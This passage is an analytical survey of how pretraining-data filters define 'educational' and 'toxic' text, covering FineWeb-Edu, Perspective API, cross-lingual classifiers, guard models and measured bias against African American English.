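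It's less clear which feature of the new style raised the scores. The researchers tried only one style, and a language model that rewrites a messy page will also tidy its grammar and put its points in order. Rewriting the same pages as clear but chatty letters would have helped separate the effect of an encyclopedic tone from the effect of better grammar and organization. Position may also matter, because the embedding model under all three classifiers in the study reads at most 512 tokens, or a few hundred words. A heading and a summary at the top of a long page could therefore strongly influence its score. The rewriting model also may not have followed its instructions on every page, and Klimaszewski and Andruszkiewicz describe their exact numbers as approximate.

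They also point out a security risk, since anyone could restyle their pages to get them past the filter and into a training corpus, and developers check pretraining text much less closely than the smaller datasets used for fine-tuning.

### A human check on the labelling model

The student classifier may have learned this bias toward encyclopedic prose from the model that labelled its training data. Master's students from a language-processing course rated 100 pages, three students to a page, and their scores averaged 0.77 points lower than the model's. Klimaszewski and Andruszkiewicz conclude from this gap that much of the problem starts with the model's labels.

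The way the researchers chose pages weakens this conclusion. They favoured pages whose classifier scores had changed most after rewriting, and they balanced the sample so that each score from the labelling model appeared about equally often.

Balancing a sample can by itself create a gap between the model's scores and the annotators' scores. Suppose both would give ordinary web pages an average score of about 1.2, but the model's labels contain random errors. The pages with high labels will then include many that the model overrated by chance. If the average human score rises by only 0.6 points for each extra point from the model, a balanced sample with an average label of 2.5 will get an average human score of 1.2 + 0.6 × 1.3, or about 2.0, which is 0.5 points lower even though the model does not overrate pages in general.

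This check used Llama 3.1, a later version than the model that labelled FineWeb-Edu's data. The result is good reason to distrust high labels on pages like these, but it doesn't reliably show how far off the original labeller was across the whole web.

### Filters that work across languages

If a filter trained in one language works in another, it can't depend only on vocabulary. *Toward Cross-Lingual Quality Classifiers for Multilingual Pretraining Data Selection* (Turki, Sabolčec and colleagues, 2026) trained a classifier on examples in Swedish, Danish, Norwegian and Icelandic, then used it to score French web pages. Its ranking of the pages had a correlation of 0.88 with the ranking by a classifier trained on French.

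They then trained billion-parameter models on the French pages that each classifier selected. The average benchmark score was 39.5 with no filter, 40.9 with the French classifier and 41.5 with the Nordic one. The 0.6-point lead is weak evidence that the Nordic classifier is better, because changing the random sample used to train a classifier moved the French results by 0.8 points. But the Nordic classifier did about as well as the French one even though it was trained on no French examples.

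Turki and colleagues hoped to find a notion of quality shared across languages, but they acknowledge that formatting could also explain the transfer. Their good examples included exam questions and chatbot conversations, and a question followed by an answer looks much the same in Danish and French. Subject matter could also explain it. The embeddings they used place words with similar meanings close together across languages, so a classifier that just gave high scores to science text would probably work in other languages too.

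In one experiment, they tried to train a classifier to judge more than surface polish. Its bad examples were not random web pages but pages that an earlier classifier had ranked between the middle and the top quarter, which tend to be fluent but not very useful. This raised the French average from 40.9 to 41.7, a gain about as large as the variation from random sampling.

A quality filter trained on English examples can also work for other languages. In *Assessing the Role of Data Quality in Training Bilingual Language Models*, Seto, ter Hoeve and colleagues (2025) trained such a filter on the English data used for DCLM's classifier. Average scores on six tasks rose from 51.6 to 54.2 in French, from 49.8 to 52.5 in German and from 51.4 to 53.1 in Chinese. The tests were translated from English, so they may favour the kind of text that a filter trained on English examples selects.

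When Seto and colleagues used FineWeb-Edu's labels instead, the filtered French text was no better than the unfiltered text. But their classifier was simple, and they counted any page with a label of 2 or more as good, a looser standard than FineWeb-Edu's own, so the result doesn't prove that "educational" is harder to transfer across languages than resemblance to DCLM's examples.

What counts as useful educational text can also vary by country. Seto and colleagues compared a Chinese "educational" corpus with FineWeb-Edu translated into Chinese. Models trained on the Chinese corpus did better on CMMLU, a set of Chinese exam questions, and the team attributes this to FineWeb-Edu's weaker coverage of some exam topics.

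Filters that use the same scoring scale can still select for different topics. Negoiță and colleagues used FineWeb-Edu's scale for their Romanian filter and sorted pages into WebOrganizer's topics. Food and dining made up similar shares of the unfiltered Romanian and English text, but the Romanian filter increased that share while the English filter reduced it. It's hard to say why, because the two projects used different labelling models and Romanian food pages may also contain more explanation.

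### Useful text below the cut-off

If scores depend heavily on subject and style, some useful pages should fall below the cut-off. In *Unlocking Latent Value*, Varshney, Lokegaonkar and colleagues (2026) looked for such pages in a private web corpus at Amazon. Three quality classifiers, combined as in Nemotron-CC, had sorted the corpus into 200 bands. Developers normally favour the top band, so the team searched below it, in bands 191 to 199 and bands 150 to 190.

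Researchers labelled pages on separate scales and trained models on pages that met various combinations of requirements. The best combination required a reading level above that of a general audience, at least moderate depth of reasoning, and content that doesn't go out of date. Only 10.3% of the text in bands 191 to 199 met these requirements.

The team measured loss on the correct answers to benchmark questions. In their largest runs, the model trained on this tenth had 13.7% lower loss on coding tests than a model trained on the whole top band, and 2.5% and 10.9% lower loss on two mathematics tests. It did slightly worse on MMLU. The same requirements also found useful text in bands 150 to 190. A model trained on that text beat the top-band model on coding but not on mathematics.

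This comparison favors the lower bands because it compares a carefully chosen tenth of their pages with all the pages in the top band. When Varshney and colleagues kept only the lasting content in the top band, that band improved too. The experiment shows that the combined quality score misses properties that matter for coding and mathematics, but not that the lower bands are better sources than the top band when both are filtered the same way.

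The most effective single requirement, that content should stay useful over time, is also closely tied to genre. News or editorial writing made up 88.9% of the text labeled most time-sensitive, and reference or educational material made up 84.3% of the text labeled fully lasting. Some of the gain may therefore come from removing news, which is consistent with the poor results for news in *Register Always Matters*.

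### Whether subject and style belong in the definition

A defender of FineWeb-Edu's filter can reply that it should take subject and clear writing into account, because both are part of what "educational" means. A physics lesson is more educational than a football report, and a well-organised explanation teaches better than a muddled one.

The scoring prompt supports this reply because it rewards both school subjects and clear writing. A labeller that followed the prompt would score some pages higher if they were rewritten well.

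The reply doesn't apply to the tea review or the worksheet page. Tasting notes introduce no concept from a school curriculum, whether they say "I" or "the user", so under the prompt's criteria the rewritten review shouldn't come close to 3. The worksheet page scored above 4 even though the lesson isn't on it. Because the researchers picked these examples, they can't show how common such errors are, but they do show that a suitable style or subject can sometimes raise a text's score even when it lacks teaching content.

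The prompt's idea of education is also narrower than the word "educational" suggests. A web page that teaches someone to fix a leaking tap is educational in the ordinary sense, although grade schools rarely teach plumbing. The low share of home and hobby pages in FineWeb-Edu's selection makes sense if the criterion is "useful for school lessons".

DCLM's developers can't defend their filter's liking for forums and comment sections in this way, since their classifier never had a written criterion.

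A more direct test would keep a page's subject, genre and style the same and change only the accuracy of its teaching. For example, one could swap "spring tide" and "neap tide" throughout the pilot's explanation, so that every sentence still reads well but the lesson is wrong. A geography teacher would mark the page down, but FineWeb-Edu's classifier might not, because it scores the page from an embedding that would probably change very little.

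## "Toxic": one word, several incompatible filters

The best-known tool for scoring "toxic" text is Perspective API, a free service from Jigsaw, a unit of Google. It gives each piece of text a score between 0 and 1. Jigsaw designed it for newspaper comment sections, and developers of language models later used it on training data.

*The fabrics of machine moderation* (Rieder and Skop, 2021) traces Perspective to a meeting between Jigsaw's researchers and women targeted by Gamergate, an online harassment campaign. The researchers concluded that abuse drives people out of discussions. Jigsaw launched Perspective in 2017, and by 2021 it handled about 500 million requests a day. Around then, engineers noticed spikes in traffic from AI companies, according to OODA Loop's *Google's Jigsaw was trying to fight toxic speech with AI* (2023). Perspective's lead engineer recalled customers who wanted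 to score millions or billions of texts within a day or a week.

Conversation AI, the research group behind the service, advised against using it for automated moderation because it made too many errors. The group recommended uses where a person makes the decision, such as helping moderators choose which comments to review. Filtering a corpus is automated moderation on a huge scale. Each mistake does less harm than it would in a comment section, because the page stays online, but no moderator would notice a pattern of mistakes.

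### "And" in the definition, "or" in the labels

Jigsaw's *Using Machine Learning to Reduce Toxicity Online* defines a toxic comment as one that is rude, disrespectful or unreasonable and also "likely to make someone leave a discussion". The people who labelled the training data followed a broader instruction, quoted by Rieder and Skop, which covered comments that were rude, disrespectful, unreasonable "or otherwise somewhat likely to make a user leave a discussion". At least ten crowdworkers rated each comment on a four-point scale, and Jigsaw combined their ratings into one label.

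Two invented comments on the harbour pilot's page about tides show how the rules differ. An old friend of the pilot writes, "Rubbish, you daft goat, neap tides come at half moon. See you in the pub." Another reader writes, "For everyone's information, the harbour authority reads this page and keeps a list of who comments."

| Comment | Rude? | Likely to make someone leave? | Published definition | Labelling instruction |
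|---|---|---|---|---|
| The friend's insult | Yes | No | Not toxic | Toxic |
| The polite warning | No | Yes | Not toxic | Toxic |

The difference could be large. If 100 of 1,000 comments are rude, 60 are likely to make someone leave and 40 are both, the definition Jigsaw published for its users covers 40 comments and the labelling instruction covers 120 (100 + 60 − 40). A classifier that copied the labels perfectly would have a precision of 33% under the published definition.

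Crowdworkers may not have read the instruction so literally. The word "otherwise" suggests that rudeness was meant as one of several ways to drive people away, and a worker who read it that way might not have marked the friend's insult as toxic. Outsiders can't easily check, because Jigsaw didn't document who the workers were, as Hartmann and colleagues point out.

Hartmann and colleagues also question whether toxic comments reliably make people leave. They cite an experiment in which removing toxic posts from feeds reduced the time people spent on social media, and a study in which toxic Twitter conversations attracted more replies. Jigsaw, however, had cited a survey in which 27% of American internet users said they had held back from posting after seeing harassment. These findings are compatible, because a thread can gain onlookers while the person under attack goes silent. A definition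 that mentions leaving therefore needs to specify who would leave.

### What a score leaves out

Perspective scores each text without the surrounding conversation, so "you daft goat" gets the same score between friends as between strangers. Jigsaw's *Research* page summarises a study in which context made some posts seem more toxic and others less. In that study, a significant share of the labels could flip when annotators didn't see the context, although adding context didn't improve the classifiers. *A study towards contextual understanding of toxicity in online conversations* found that raters judged more samples toxic when they could see the context. Reading comments in isolation can therefore lead to missed insults as well as false alarms.

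The service also reads only the first 501 characters of a text, or roughly 85 words of English. Hartmann and colleagues say the published documentation omits this limit. Most comments are short enough to be read in full, but if a developer submits a web page of 5,000 characters, only the first tenth affects its score, and most web pages exceed the limit. The developer can split the page and score each piece, but then has to choose how many high-scoring pieces are enough to remove the page, and each piece has even less context.

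Rieder and Skop emphasise that a Perspective score expresses how likely readers are to see a text as toxic, not how severe it is. In Perspective's documentation, as a user quotes it on GitHub, a score of 0.8 for "You are an idiot" means that 8 out of 10 people would find the comment toxic. A filter built on such scores would remove a crude insult that everyone recognises before a veiled threat that only some readers notice.

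Perspective's score can be far off even as an estimate of readers' opinions. *Designing Toxic Content Classification for a Diversity of Perspectives* reports that when Perspective rated content 90% likely to be toxic, only half of the study's participants agreed. One likely reason, according to Hartmann and colleagues, is that Jigsaw normalised the scores on a dataset where half the comments were toxic.

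A short calculation shows why that matters. Suppose the scores are exactly right on the balanced dataset. A score of 0.9 then means that a toxic comment is 0.9/0.1 = 9 times as likely as a harmless one to get that score. If only 1 comment in 100 is toxic in a real collection, the odds that a comment scoring 0.9 is toxic are

9 × (1/99) = 1/11,

which is a probability of about 8%. If 1 in 10 is toxic, the probability is 50%. The same score can thus be strong evidence in an abusive forum and weak evidence on a cookery site.

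Developers have no standard cut-off either. OpenDCAI's *PerspectiveFilter* (2025), a ready-made component for preparing training data, removes text that scores above 0.5 by default. Hartmann and colleagues describe 0.7 as a common choice that researchers often fail to report.

### Retraining without notice

Jigsaw had to keep updating Perspective's model because slurs and coded language change. In 2018 it still numbered its releases, but Hartmann and colleagues object that users couldn't keep using an old version and had no full list of changes. When they scored a large archive of text in 2026, the service gave no version number, so they recorded the time of each query instead.

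A 2023 study by Pozzobon and colleagues applied a later version of Perspective to RealToxicityPrompts, a set of sentence openings used to test whether language models continue them with toxic text. About 10,000 prompts moved from toxic to non-toxic and only 232 moved in the other direction, so the number labelled toxic fell by 49%. The new scores also changed the ranking of 37 language models on a toxicity benchmark.

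Random error would have moved prompts in both directions, so the new version was evidently more lenient on this material. It may also have been more accurate. But two teams using the same cut-off in different years could have removed very different text while both reporting that they had filtered for toxicity with Perspective.

### One tool for filtering and grading

Hartmann and colleagues searched three databases and found 241 papers that use or study Perspective. In 83, researchers tested it as a baseline for detecting abusive language. They used it to evaluate language models in 61, to study online discussion in 50, and to filter pretraining data in 29. The other 18 were critiques. The first author sorted the papers by hand, mostly from short passages around each mention of the tool. A language model used to check the sorting agreed on 80.3% of the categories, so the individual counts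 are approximate.

Many of these papers used the score to measure something other than toxicity, such as hate speech or political incivility. In one test on tweets by members of Congress, Perspective's F1 against human labels for incivility did not exceed 0.33 at any cut-off.

The paper's most important argument about data filtering concerns using the same tool to filter a model's training data and then grade the model. Suppose a corpus contains 1,000 hateful passages. Perspective flags the 600 that use open insults, misses the 400 that express the same hatred politely, and mistakenly flags 300 harmless passages. The developers remove everything it flags and train a model on the rest.

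The model can still learn to produce hateful text from the 400 politely worded passages. Perspective then misses polite hatred in the model's output for the same reason it missed it in the training data, so the model scores well. A grader with different blind spots would reveal this problem. But no toxicity grader would reveal that the filter had removed 300 harmless passages, because it measures only what the model writes. Detecting that loss requires a different test, such as whether the model can interpret the kind of language used in those passages.

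Hartmann and colleagues conclude that the field's working definition of toxicity "collapsed into a single system's decision threshold". This is the strongest form of operational definition, because the same procedure is used to label text as toxic and to judge whether text has been labelled correctly.

The argument is sound, but how often it applies is unclear from the survey, which lists each paper under only one use and so doesn't count the projects that used Perspective for both filtering and grading. Hartmann and colleagues acknowledge that their case rests on qualitative evidence and the literature search, and that they haven't measured the size of the effect.

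The paper also acknowledges that the attention Perspective received makes it look worse than its rivals. Jigsaw published documentation, datasets and evaluations of the tool's bias, so critics had much more to examine than with closed competitors. In real-world tests, Perspective detected hate speech very poorly but still did better than academic classifiers. The paper doesn't test any replacement or estimate what one would cost, and its requirements for a successor mainly reflect researchers' priorities.

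### What replaces Perspective

Jigsaw's *Sunset Announcement and Transition Period* says Perspective will close on 31 December 2026. Jigsaw offers no direct help with migration and names no successor, though it says Perspective has inspired various other tools. Jigsaw has moved on to other projects, including Sensemaking, a set of programs that PYMNTS's *Google Helps Local Governments Communicate Via AI* (2026) says helps local governments collect residents' opinions.

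No single tool has replaced Perspective. Discourse, which makes forum software, recommends that its users switch to general language models through its AI plugin. OpenAI has a free moderation service with 13 fixed categories, but OpenAI can change the underlying model without changing the name users call, which could repeat the problem of silent retraining.

Anyone can download Detoxify, the most widely used open alternative to Perspective, and a downloaded copy won't change without notice. But its developers trained it on data from three public competitions run by Jigsaw, so Jigsaw's labels will continue to influence what counts as "toxic" after Perspective has closed. Detoxify covers 7 languages, compared with Perspective's 18, and according to its documentation, it scores profanity as toxic regardless of the author's intent.

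Between May and August 2026, Hartmann and colleagues also used Perspective to score 5.9 million pieces of text from 77 datasets, and they have published the scores. Researchers can compare a new classifier with Perspective on those texts, but after the shutdown nobody will be able to check how Perspective would have scored any other text.

### Seven filters on the same web pages

Developers have used many filters besides Perspective. In *What Are They Filtering Out?*, Stranisci and Hardmeier (2026) tested how far these filters agree. They began with 55 technical reports on English language models and identified eight ways of dealing with harmful text, including word lists, toxicity classifiers, blocklists of websites and quality filters. The reports on ten models, including GPT-4, Claude and DeepSeek-V3, didn't mention any. In its Gemini report, Google said only that it removed harmful content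 according to its policies, without giving a definition, instruction or cut-off.

Stranisci and Hardmeier then ran seven filters on five samples of Common Crawl from August 2024, each with about 103,000 English documents. Two filters were word lists. One was a "bad words" list from the stock-photo company Shutterstock, which C4's developers had used, and the other came from Hatebase, a collection of hateful terms. Three were toxicity classifiers: Perspective with a cut-off of 0.8, the program profanity-check, and a fastText classifier, trained on Jigsaw's data, that the Allen Institute had used for Dolma. The last two were GPT-3-style quality filters that used Wikipedia and Reddit-linked pages as reference sets.

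They applied the filters to text that mentioned people with entries in Wikidata, a public database, so they could count how many mentions of men and women each filter removed. They also divided people into "Western" and "post-colonial" groups by origin and, in some cases, ethnic minority, which put African Americans in the post-colonial group.

| Filter | Western women | Western men | Post-colonial women | Post-colonial men |
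|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shutterstock word list | 4.2% | 2.3% | 3.0% | 1.6% |
| Hatebase word list | 0.5% | 0.4% | 0.9% | 0.6% |
| Perspective | 0.13% | 0.11% | 0.11% | 0.11% |
| fastText | 0.9% | 0.3% | 0.7% | 0.3% |
| profanity-check | 0.89% | 0.21% | 0.52% | 0.22% |
| Quality, Wikipedia | 12.7% | 15.1% | 11.2% | 17.2% |
| Quality, Reddit links | 33.1% | 44.6% | 33.4% | 42.6% |

The filters differ in how much they remove. The Shutterstock list removed about 30 times as many mentions of Western women as Perspective did.

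They also remove different text. Perspective flagged 459 sentences, profanity-check 2,155 and fastText 2,649. Most of Perspective's sentences were also on the other lists, as expected with a strict cut-off. But profanity-check flagged only 35.8% of the sentences that fastText flagged, or about 950. That is roughly a quarter of the 3,860 or so sentences that at least one of the two flagged. Different cut-offs explain some of this mismatch but not most of it, because profanity-check flagged enough sentences that it could have covered 81% of fastText's.

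The most frequent matches for the Shutterstock list were "dick", "sex", "porn", "ass" and "nude", so a developer who picks it is mainly filtering for pornography. For Hatebase they were "slave", "married to", "blacks", "dykes" and "of white", so a developer who picks that list is filtering for racism and misogyny. But "married to" is also an ordinary phrase in biographies, and some of the matches for "dick" are probably first names, since all of the text in this test mentions a named person.

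### Mentions of women and toxic text that survives

All five toxicity filters removed a larger share of mentions of women than of men when the Western and post-colonial groups are combined. The gap is clear for profanity-check, fastText and the Shutterstock list, but tiny for Perspective, where the difference between 0.13% and 0.11% amounts to about four of the 22,185 mentions of Western women in the sample. The pattern also doesn't hold for every pair of groups, since Hatebase removed a slightly smaller share of mentions of Western women than of post-colonial men.

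Much of the gap probably comes from pornographic pages. Pornographic actor was the most common occupation in the removed mentions of Western women, but it wasn't in the top five in the unfiltered text. For post-colonial women, "model" was in the top five in the removed mentions but not in the unfiltered text. Stranisci and Hardmeier accept that removing some of this material isn't necessarily bad. Still, a developer who wants to remove pornography also ends up with a corpus that mentions women slightly less often, an effect that the label "toxic" doesn't describe.

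The Shutterstock list has little effect on the whole corpus. Women account for 21.5% of the mentions in the unfiltered samples and 21.2% after filtering with the list. The quality filters have a larger effect and raise women's share, because they remove more mentions of men. With Reddit-linked pages as the reference set, the share rises to 24.7%.

Stranisci and Hardmeier found that sentences flagged by the word lists and toxicity classifiers made up a larger share of the text after quality filtering than before. The Wikipedia filter kept 85% of all sentences, but 93.5% of the flagged ones according to the paper's text, or 90.5% according to one of its tables. The Reddit-link filter kept 55% of all sentences and 69.3% of the flagged ones.

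However, the flagged sentences aren't necessarily harmful. They include matches for phrases such as "married to", and the comparison includes no human judgement of whether they were toxic. A good biography could easily pass the quality filter, rightly, and still be flagged by Hatebase. The result does show that "high quality" and "non-toxic" are different criteria in practice, so text that passes one filter may fail the other.

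The study acknowledges other limits. Wikidata has more entries for men than for women and more for Westerners than for other people, and the method misses anyone a page describes without naming. The method also measures who appears in the text, not who wrote it, so it doesn't show whether toxicity classifiers remove the writing of particular groups, such as speakers of African American English.

### Five scales instead of one

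In *Toxicity of the Commons*, Arnett, Jones and colleagues (2024) avoid a single scale for toxicity. They were preparing Common Corpus, a collection of public-domain text, mostly books and newspapers from the 18th and 19th centuries. An existing toxicity classifier did badly on this material. It gave higher scores to text with many capital letters, and words such as "fear" and "army" affected its scores. A word list would also have flagged harmless text, because in one set of old newspapers every use of "bitch" referred to a dog or other animal.

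The team replaced "toxic" with five scales, each running from 0 to 3:

- bias about race or origin
- bias about gender or sexuality
- religious bias
- bias about disability
- violence and abuse

On each scale, a score of 0 covers text that mentions a stereotype or an act of violence objectively, 1 covers implied bias, 2 covers bias that is clear but not aggressive, and 3 covers open promotion of hatred or calls for violence. Annotators ignored slurs when scoring so that the scores would not depend on particular words, as word-list filters do.

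A few people labelled a very small set of texts (15 in one place in the paper, ten in another). The team compared three language models against these labels, chose Llama 3.1 and had it label 2 million texts. They then trained a student classifier called Celadon on about 640,000 of them. Celadon labels 100,000 texts in 5 minutes, which takes Llama 205 minutes on the same processor.

Arnett and colleagues warn that Celadon's high accuracy against Llama's labels on some scales is misleading. For disability, accuracy is 98.5%, but 97.9% of the training texts score 0 on that scale, so a classifier that always output 0 would be almost as accurate. On a measure that adjusts for this imbalance, Celadon scores between 70% and 75% on all five scales.

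To turn the five scores into a decision, the team goes back to a single number by adding them up. Texts with a total of 3 or less stay as they are, unless one scale has a score of 3. Those texts, and texts with a total of 4 to 6, count as "mild" toxicity. Texts with a total of 7 or more count as toxic.

Because the scores are added, a text with high scores on two scales can count as less toxic than one with lower scores on all five. An old pamphlet that calls for violence against immigrants might score 3 for race, 3 for violence and 0 on the other scales. Its total of 6 would count as mild. A novel that promotes no hatred and calls for no violence could score 2, 2, 1, 1 and 1, and its total of 7 would count as toxic. The team sensibly wanted lenient cut-offs because public-domain text is scarce, but a rule based on both the total and the highest score would have caught the pamphlet.

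Unusually, the team has a language model write content warnings for mildly toxic texts and rewrite the worst ones without the toxic content, rather than simply deleting them. Llama 3.1 writes the warnings, and it also supplied Celadon's labels. It can correct cases where Celadon failed to reproduce its judgments, but it is unlikely to correct errors in those judgments, so some of the circularity that Hartmann and colleagues describe remains.

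### Policies written at the time of use

Guard models such as Meta's Llama Guard and Google's ShieldGemma are language models that check text against a written policy. Users can supply that policy along with the text, so they can change the definition of "toxic" without training a new classifier. A newspaper that disagreed with Perspective's labelling instruction could only move the cut-off, but with a guard model it can change "rude *and* likely to make someone leave" to "rude *or* likely to make someone leave" in the policy.

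Hartmann and colleagues consider this an improvement, but they point out that it leaves the definition to whoever writes the policy, and that people track versions of their prompts no more carefully than Jigsaw tracked versions of its models. They conclude that no available classifier both states clearly what it measures and lets users return to a fixed version.

Both approaches make the definition easier to criticise. A historian who thinks Celadon treats war reporting as toxic can object to the violence scale without rejecting the other four. She can also check whether the fault lies in the scale's wording, in Llama's labels or in Celadon's imitation of them, because Arnett and colleagues published all three. With a guard model, a critic can try a new sentence in the policy and see what changes.

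A guard model may not follow the written policy it is given. The two comments on the pilot's page can be used to test this. The model should let both through under the "and" policy and flag both under the "or" policy. If its answers stay the same, it is applying some other criterion for toxicity that it learned in training, and editing the policy gives the user less control than it seems to.

Another obstacle is the expense of running the guard model on a whole pretraining corpus. Developers would be tempted to have it label only a sample and to train a small student model on the labels, as they do for other filters. The student would learn one fixed definition, so if they later changed "or" to "and", they would have to label the sample and train the student again.

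People also can't object to a filter unless they know it has affected them. A reader whose comment disappears from a newspaper's website may notice and complain, but the harbour pilot would get no message that a toxicity filter had left his page out of a training corpus. In practice, objections have to come from researchers who can compare the removed text with the kept text. C4's developers made that comparison possible by releasing filtered and unfiltered versions of the corpus. Stranisci and Hardmeier found that most recent developers release neither their filtering code nor the results.

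## Dialects and groups that filters remove

Filters can treat pages differently depending on who wrote them as well as whom they mention. Researchers have studied this most closely for African American English, which has its own grammar. For example, *be* marks a habit in "He be driving", and speakers can leave out *is*, as in "He at home". People who label text for toxicity or quality may not know these rules.

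### Toxicity labels on tweets

*The Risk of Racial Bias in Hate Speech Detection* (Sap, Card and colleagues, 2019) examined two collections of tweets often used to train toxicity classifiers. Crowdworkers had labelled about 25,000 tweets in one and 100,000 in the other. A dialect detector estimated from each tweet's words how likely it was to be in African American English (AAE). That estimate had a correlation of 0.42 with the label "offensive" in the smaller collection and 0.35 with "abusive" in the larger one.

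They then trained a classifier on each collection. Among test tweets that the crowdworkers had not labelled offensive, the first classifier flagged 46.3% of AAE tweets as offensive, compared with 9.0% of tweets in white-aligned English (English with vocabulary typical of white Americans). A developer who checked only accuracy would still have concluded that the classifier worked better for AAE, where it was 94.3% accurate, against 87.5% for white-aligned English. Accuracy was higher on AAE because the crowdworkers had labelled more than three quarters of all tweets in that collection offensive, and AAE tweets especially often, so a classifier that readily flags AAE usually matches their labels.

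Sap and colleagues also tested whether annotators change their labels when they know the dialect. They collected new judgements of 1,351 tweets from three separate groups of crowdworkers. Workers who saw only the text said that an AAE tweet could offend someone in 42.5% of their answers. The figure was 33.1% among workers who also saw the likely dialect, and 30.1% among those told to consider the author's likely race. Some workers may have wanted to avoid seeming prejudiced, so the lower figures aren't necessarily the right ones. But the experiment shows that many "offensive" labels depended on what the annotator knew about the speaker.

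*Annotators with Attitudes* (2021) found that annotators who scored highly on a scale of racist beliefs were more likely to rate AAE posts as racist. The annotators' race made no difference to their ratings of AAE, which the researchers had not expected.

### From labels to training data

In *Documenting Large Webtext Corpora*, Dodge, Sap and colleagues (2021) looked for similar effects in pretraining data by comparing C4 with a version made without its list of "bad words". The list had removed 7.6% of documents, reducing the corpus from 395 million to 365 million, and 21% of tokens, probably because a long document has more chances to contain a listed word. They found that the list disproportionately removed text in AAE and text about LGBTQ+ identities.

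In *Data Caricatures*, Deas, Vente and colleagues (2025) ran a dialect detector on versions of C4 with and without the word-list filter. It identified 447,032 AAE documents in the version without the filter and 280,604 in the version with it, so the list removed about 37% of them, nearly five times the overall rate. The word list uses neither annotators nor a classifier, so biased labels or a badly trained classifier can't explain the difference.

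Xu, Pathak and colleagues (2021), in *Detoxifying Language Models Risks Marginalizing Minority Voices*, used four methods to make GPT-2, an early OpenAI language model, less toxic, and studied how this changed the model. One method fine-tuned it on comments labelled non-toxic, which resembles data filtering. The others used a classifier or a second language model to influence or select its output.

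The researchers tested the models on non-toxic AAE tweets and on versions of the same tweets in white-aligned English. The original GPT-2's perplexity was already about three times as high on the AAE versions. Detoxification widened the gap, and more so the stronger it was. At the most extreme setting of one method, perplexity on AAE was almost 400 times as high as on white-aligned English. Such a model would be useless in practice, but the gap also grew under milder settings.

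Crowdworkers compared continuations of 100 half-tweets, 50 in each dialect, and also found that the detoxified models did worse on the AAE half-tweets, particularly at staying on topic.

Xu and colleagues used models trained with toxicity labels, but three of their methods did not change the training data. Welbl and colleagues at DeepMind used Perspective to filter the pretraining data. In *Challenges in Detoxifying Language Models* (2021), they reported that reducing toxicity also worsened coverage of marginalised groups' dialects and of texts about those groups.

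### Twelve corpora and sixteen filters

Deas and colleagues ran the broadest survey of AAE in pretraining data. They searched 12 openly available corpora, sampling the four largest. The table shows some of the results.

| Corpus | Share of documents identified as AAE |
|---|---|
| RedPajama-v2 | 0.18% |
| C4 without the word list | 0.11% |
| C4 | 0.07% |
| FineWeb | 0.03% |
| DCLM's filtered corpus | 0.01% |
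| RedPajama | 0.007% |
| FineWeb-Edu | 0.0009% |

RedPajama-v2 is a large pool of lightly filtered web text that its developers published for others to filter. Its share is estimated from a sample and could plausibly be anywhere from 0.09% to 0.27%. FineWeb-Edu has the lowest share, about a thirtieth of FineWeb's, and the "educational" classifier probably accounts for most of the difference.

The team then tested 16 filters on documents from RedPajama-v2. They used 235,490 documents that the detector rated at least 80% likely to be AAE and as many that it rated at least 80% likely to be White Mainstream English, the variety associated with white Americans and common on Wikipedia. The filters were a language identifier, Dolma's toxicity classifier, eight quality filters based on reference sets, FineWeb-Edu's classifier, a language model that rates quality, and QuRating's four criteria.

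Thirteen of the 16 filters gave White Mainstream English higher average scores, including the language identifier and the toxicity classifier. Two of the three exceptions were quality filters that use Wikipedia as their reference set, which is surprising because Wikipedia is written almost entirely in White Mainstream English. Other filters with Wikipedia in their reference sets did score White Mainstream English higher.

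These results compare average scores, so they don't show how many documents each filter would remove. A small difference in averages can greatly affect how many documents are removed at a strict cut-off but have little effect at a loose one. The AAE documents were also about a third shorter, and some quality filters favour long documents.

A second test compared three sources of AAE: transcripts of conversations, song lyrics and tweets. Eleven of the 16 filters scored the transcripts highest. Filters therefore don't reject all AAE text, but transcripts of everyday speech are rare on the web. The test included no White Mainstream English, so it can't separate the effects of dialect and genre on low scores.

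### What the dialect detector picks out

All these counts depend on the dialect detector, which other researchers developed for tweets. To check it on web pages, Deas and colleagues asked three native AAE speakers who had studied linguistics to read documents from C4.

| Detector's estimate that a document is AAE | Share in which readers found AAE features |
|---|---|
| 50–60% | 44.7% |
| 60–70% | 36.3% |
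| 70–80% | 36.7% |
| 80–90% | 30.9% |
| 90% or more | 23.0% |

The detector was wrong more often than right, and did worst when it was most confident. Many of the false matches were lists of search terms or the names of artists such as Lil Wayne. The check's five ranges contain about 60,000 documents, a minority of the 280,604 that the detector counted as AAE for the C4 figure. The detector counted a document as AAE when that was the most likely of its categories, often with an estimate below 50%.

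These corpora could therefore contain less AAE than the table of corpora indicates. They could also contain more, since a detector built for tweets may miss AAE in longer texts. Comparisons between corpora are more reliable than the absolute numbers, but they can still mislead, because a filter that removes lists of rap songs would also appear to remove AAE.

The filter test has the same weakness, because it used only documents with AAE estimates of at least 80%, and in C4 fewer than a third of such documents contained AAE features. If RedPajama-v2 is similar, most of the "AAE" documents in the test weren't AAE, and some filters may have been responding to spam or music pages. So the finding that 13 of 16 filters favour White Mainstream English is weaker evidence of dialect bias than it first appears.

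A page can contain genuine AAE features without representing how people speak. Readers judged that 51% of the C4 texts with such features were probably not written by native speakers. Some were advertisements in which companies imitated AAE. About 12% of the documents that the detector identified in C4 shared a run of at least eight tokens with hip hop lyrics. Adding more documents like these would raise the AAE share without giving the model much ordinary AAE to learn from.

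### School newspapers and GPT-3's filter

Some studies use text whose origin is known, so they don't need a dialect detector. In *Whose Language Counts as High Quality?*, Gururangan, Card and colleagues (2022) rebuilt GPT-3's quality filter, used it to score 910,000 articles from 1,410 American high-school newspapers, and then linked the schools to data about their surroundings.

Newspapers from larger schools and from wealthier, more urban and better-educated areas had higher average scores. Each effect is small after adjusting for the others. A one-point rise in the score, on a scale of 0 to 100, goes with any one of these changes:

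- 14 percentage points more of the county's population living in urban areas
- 17 percentage points more adults with a degree
- a doubling of local home values

The effects can add up. The model predicts that articles from a school in an entirely urban county, where 60% of adults have degrees and a typical home costs 400,000 dollars, will score about 12 points higher than articles from a school in an entirely rural county where the figures are 15% and 100,000 dollars. Under GPT-3's sampling rule, an article scoring 0.34 is nearly twice as likely to be kept as one scoring 0.22.

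Together, the school and neighbourhood characteristics explain only 14% of the variation in scores between newspapers. When Gururangan and colleagues added race, the shares of Black and Hispanic students had no significant association with the score. The study therefore provides evidence about wealth, education and place, but little about AAE, which students may avoid in a school newspaper anyway.

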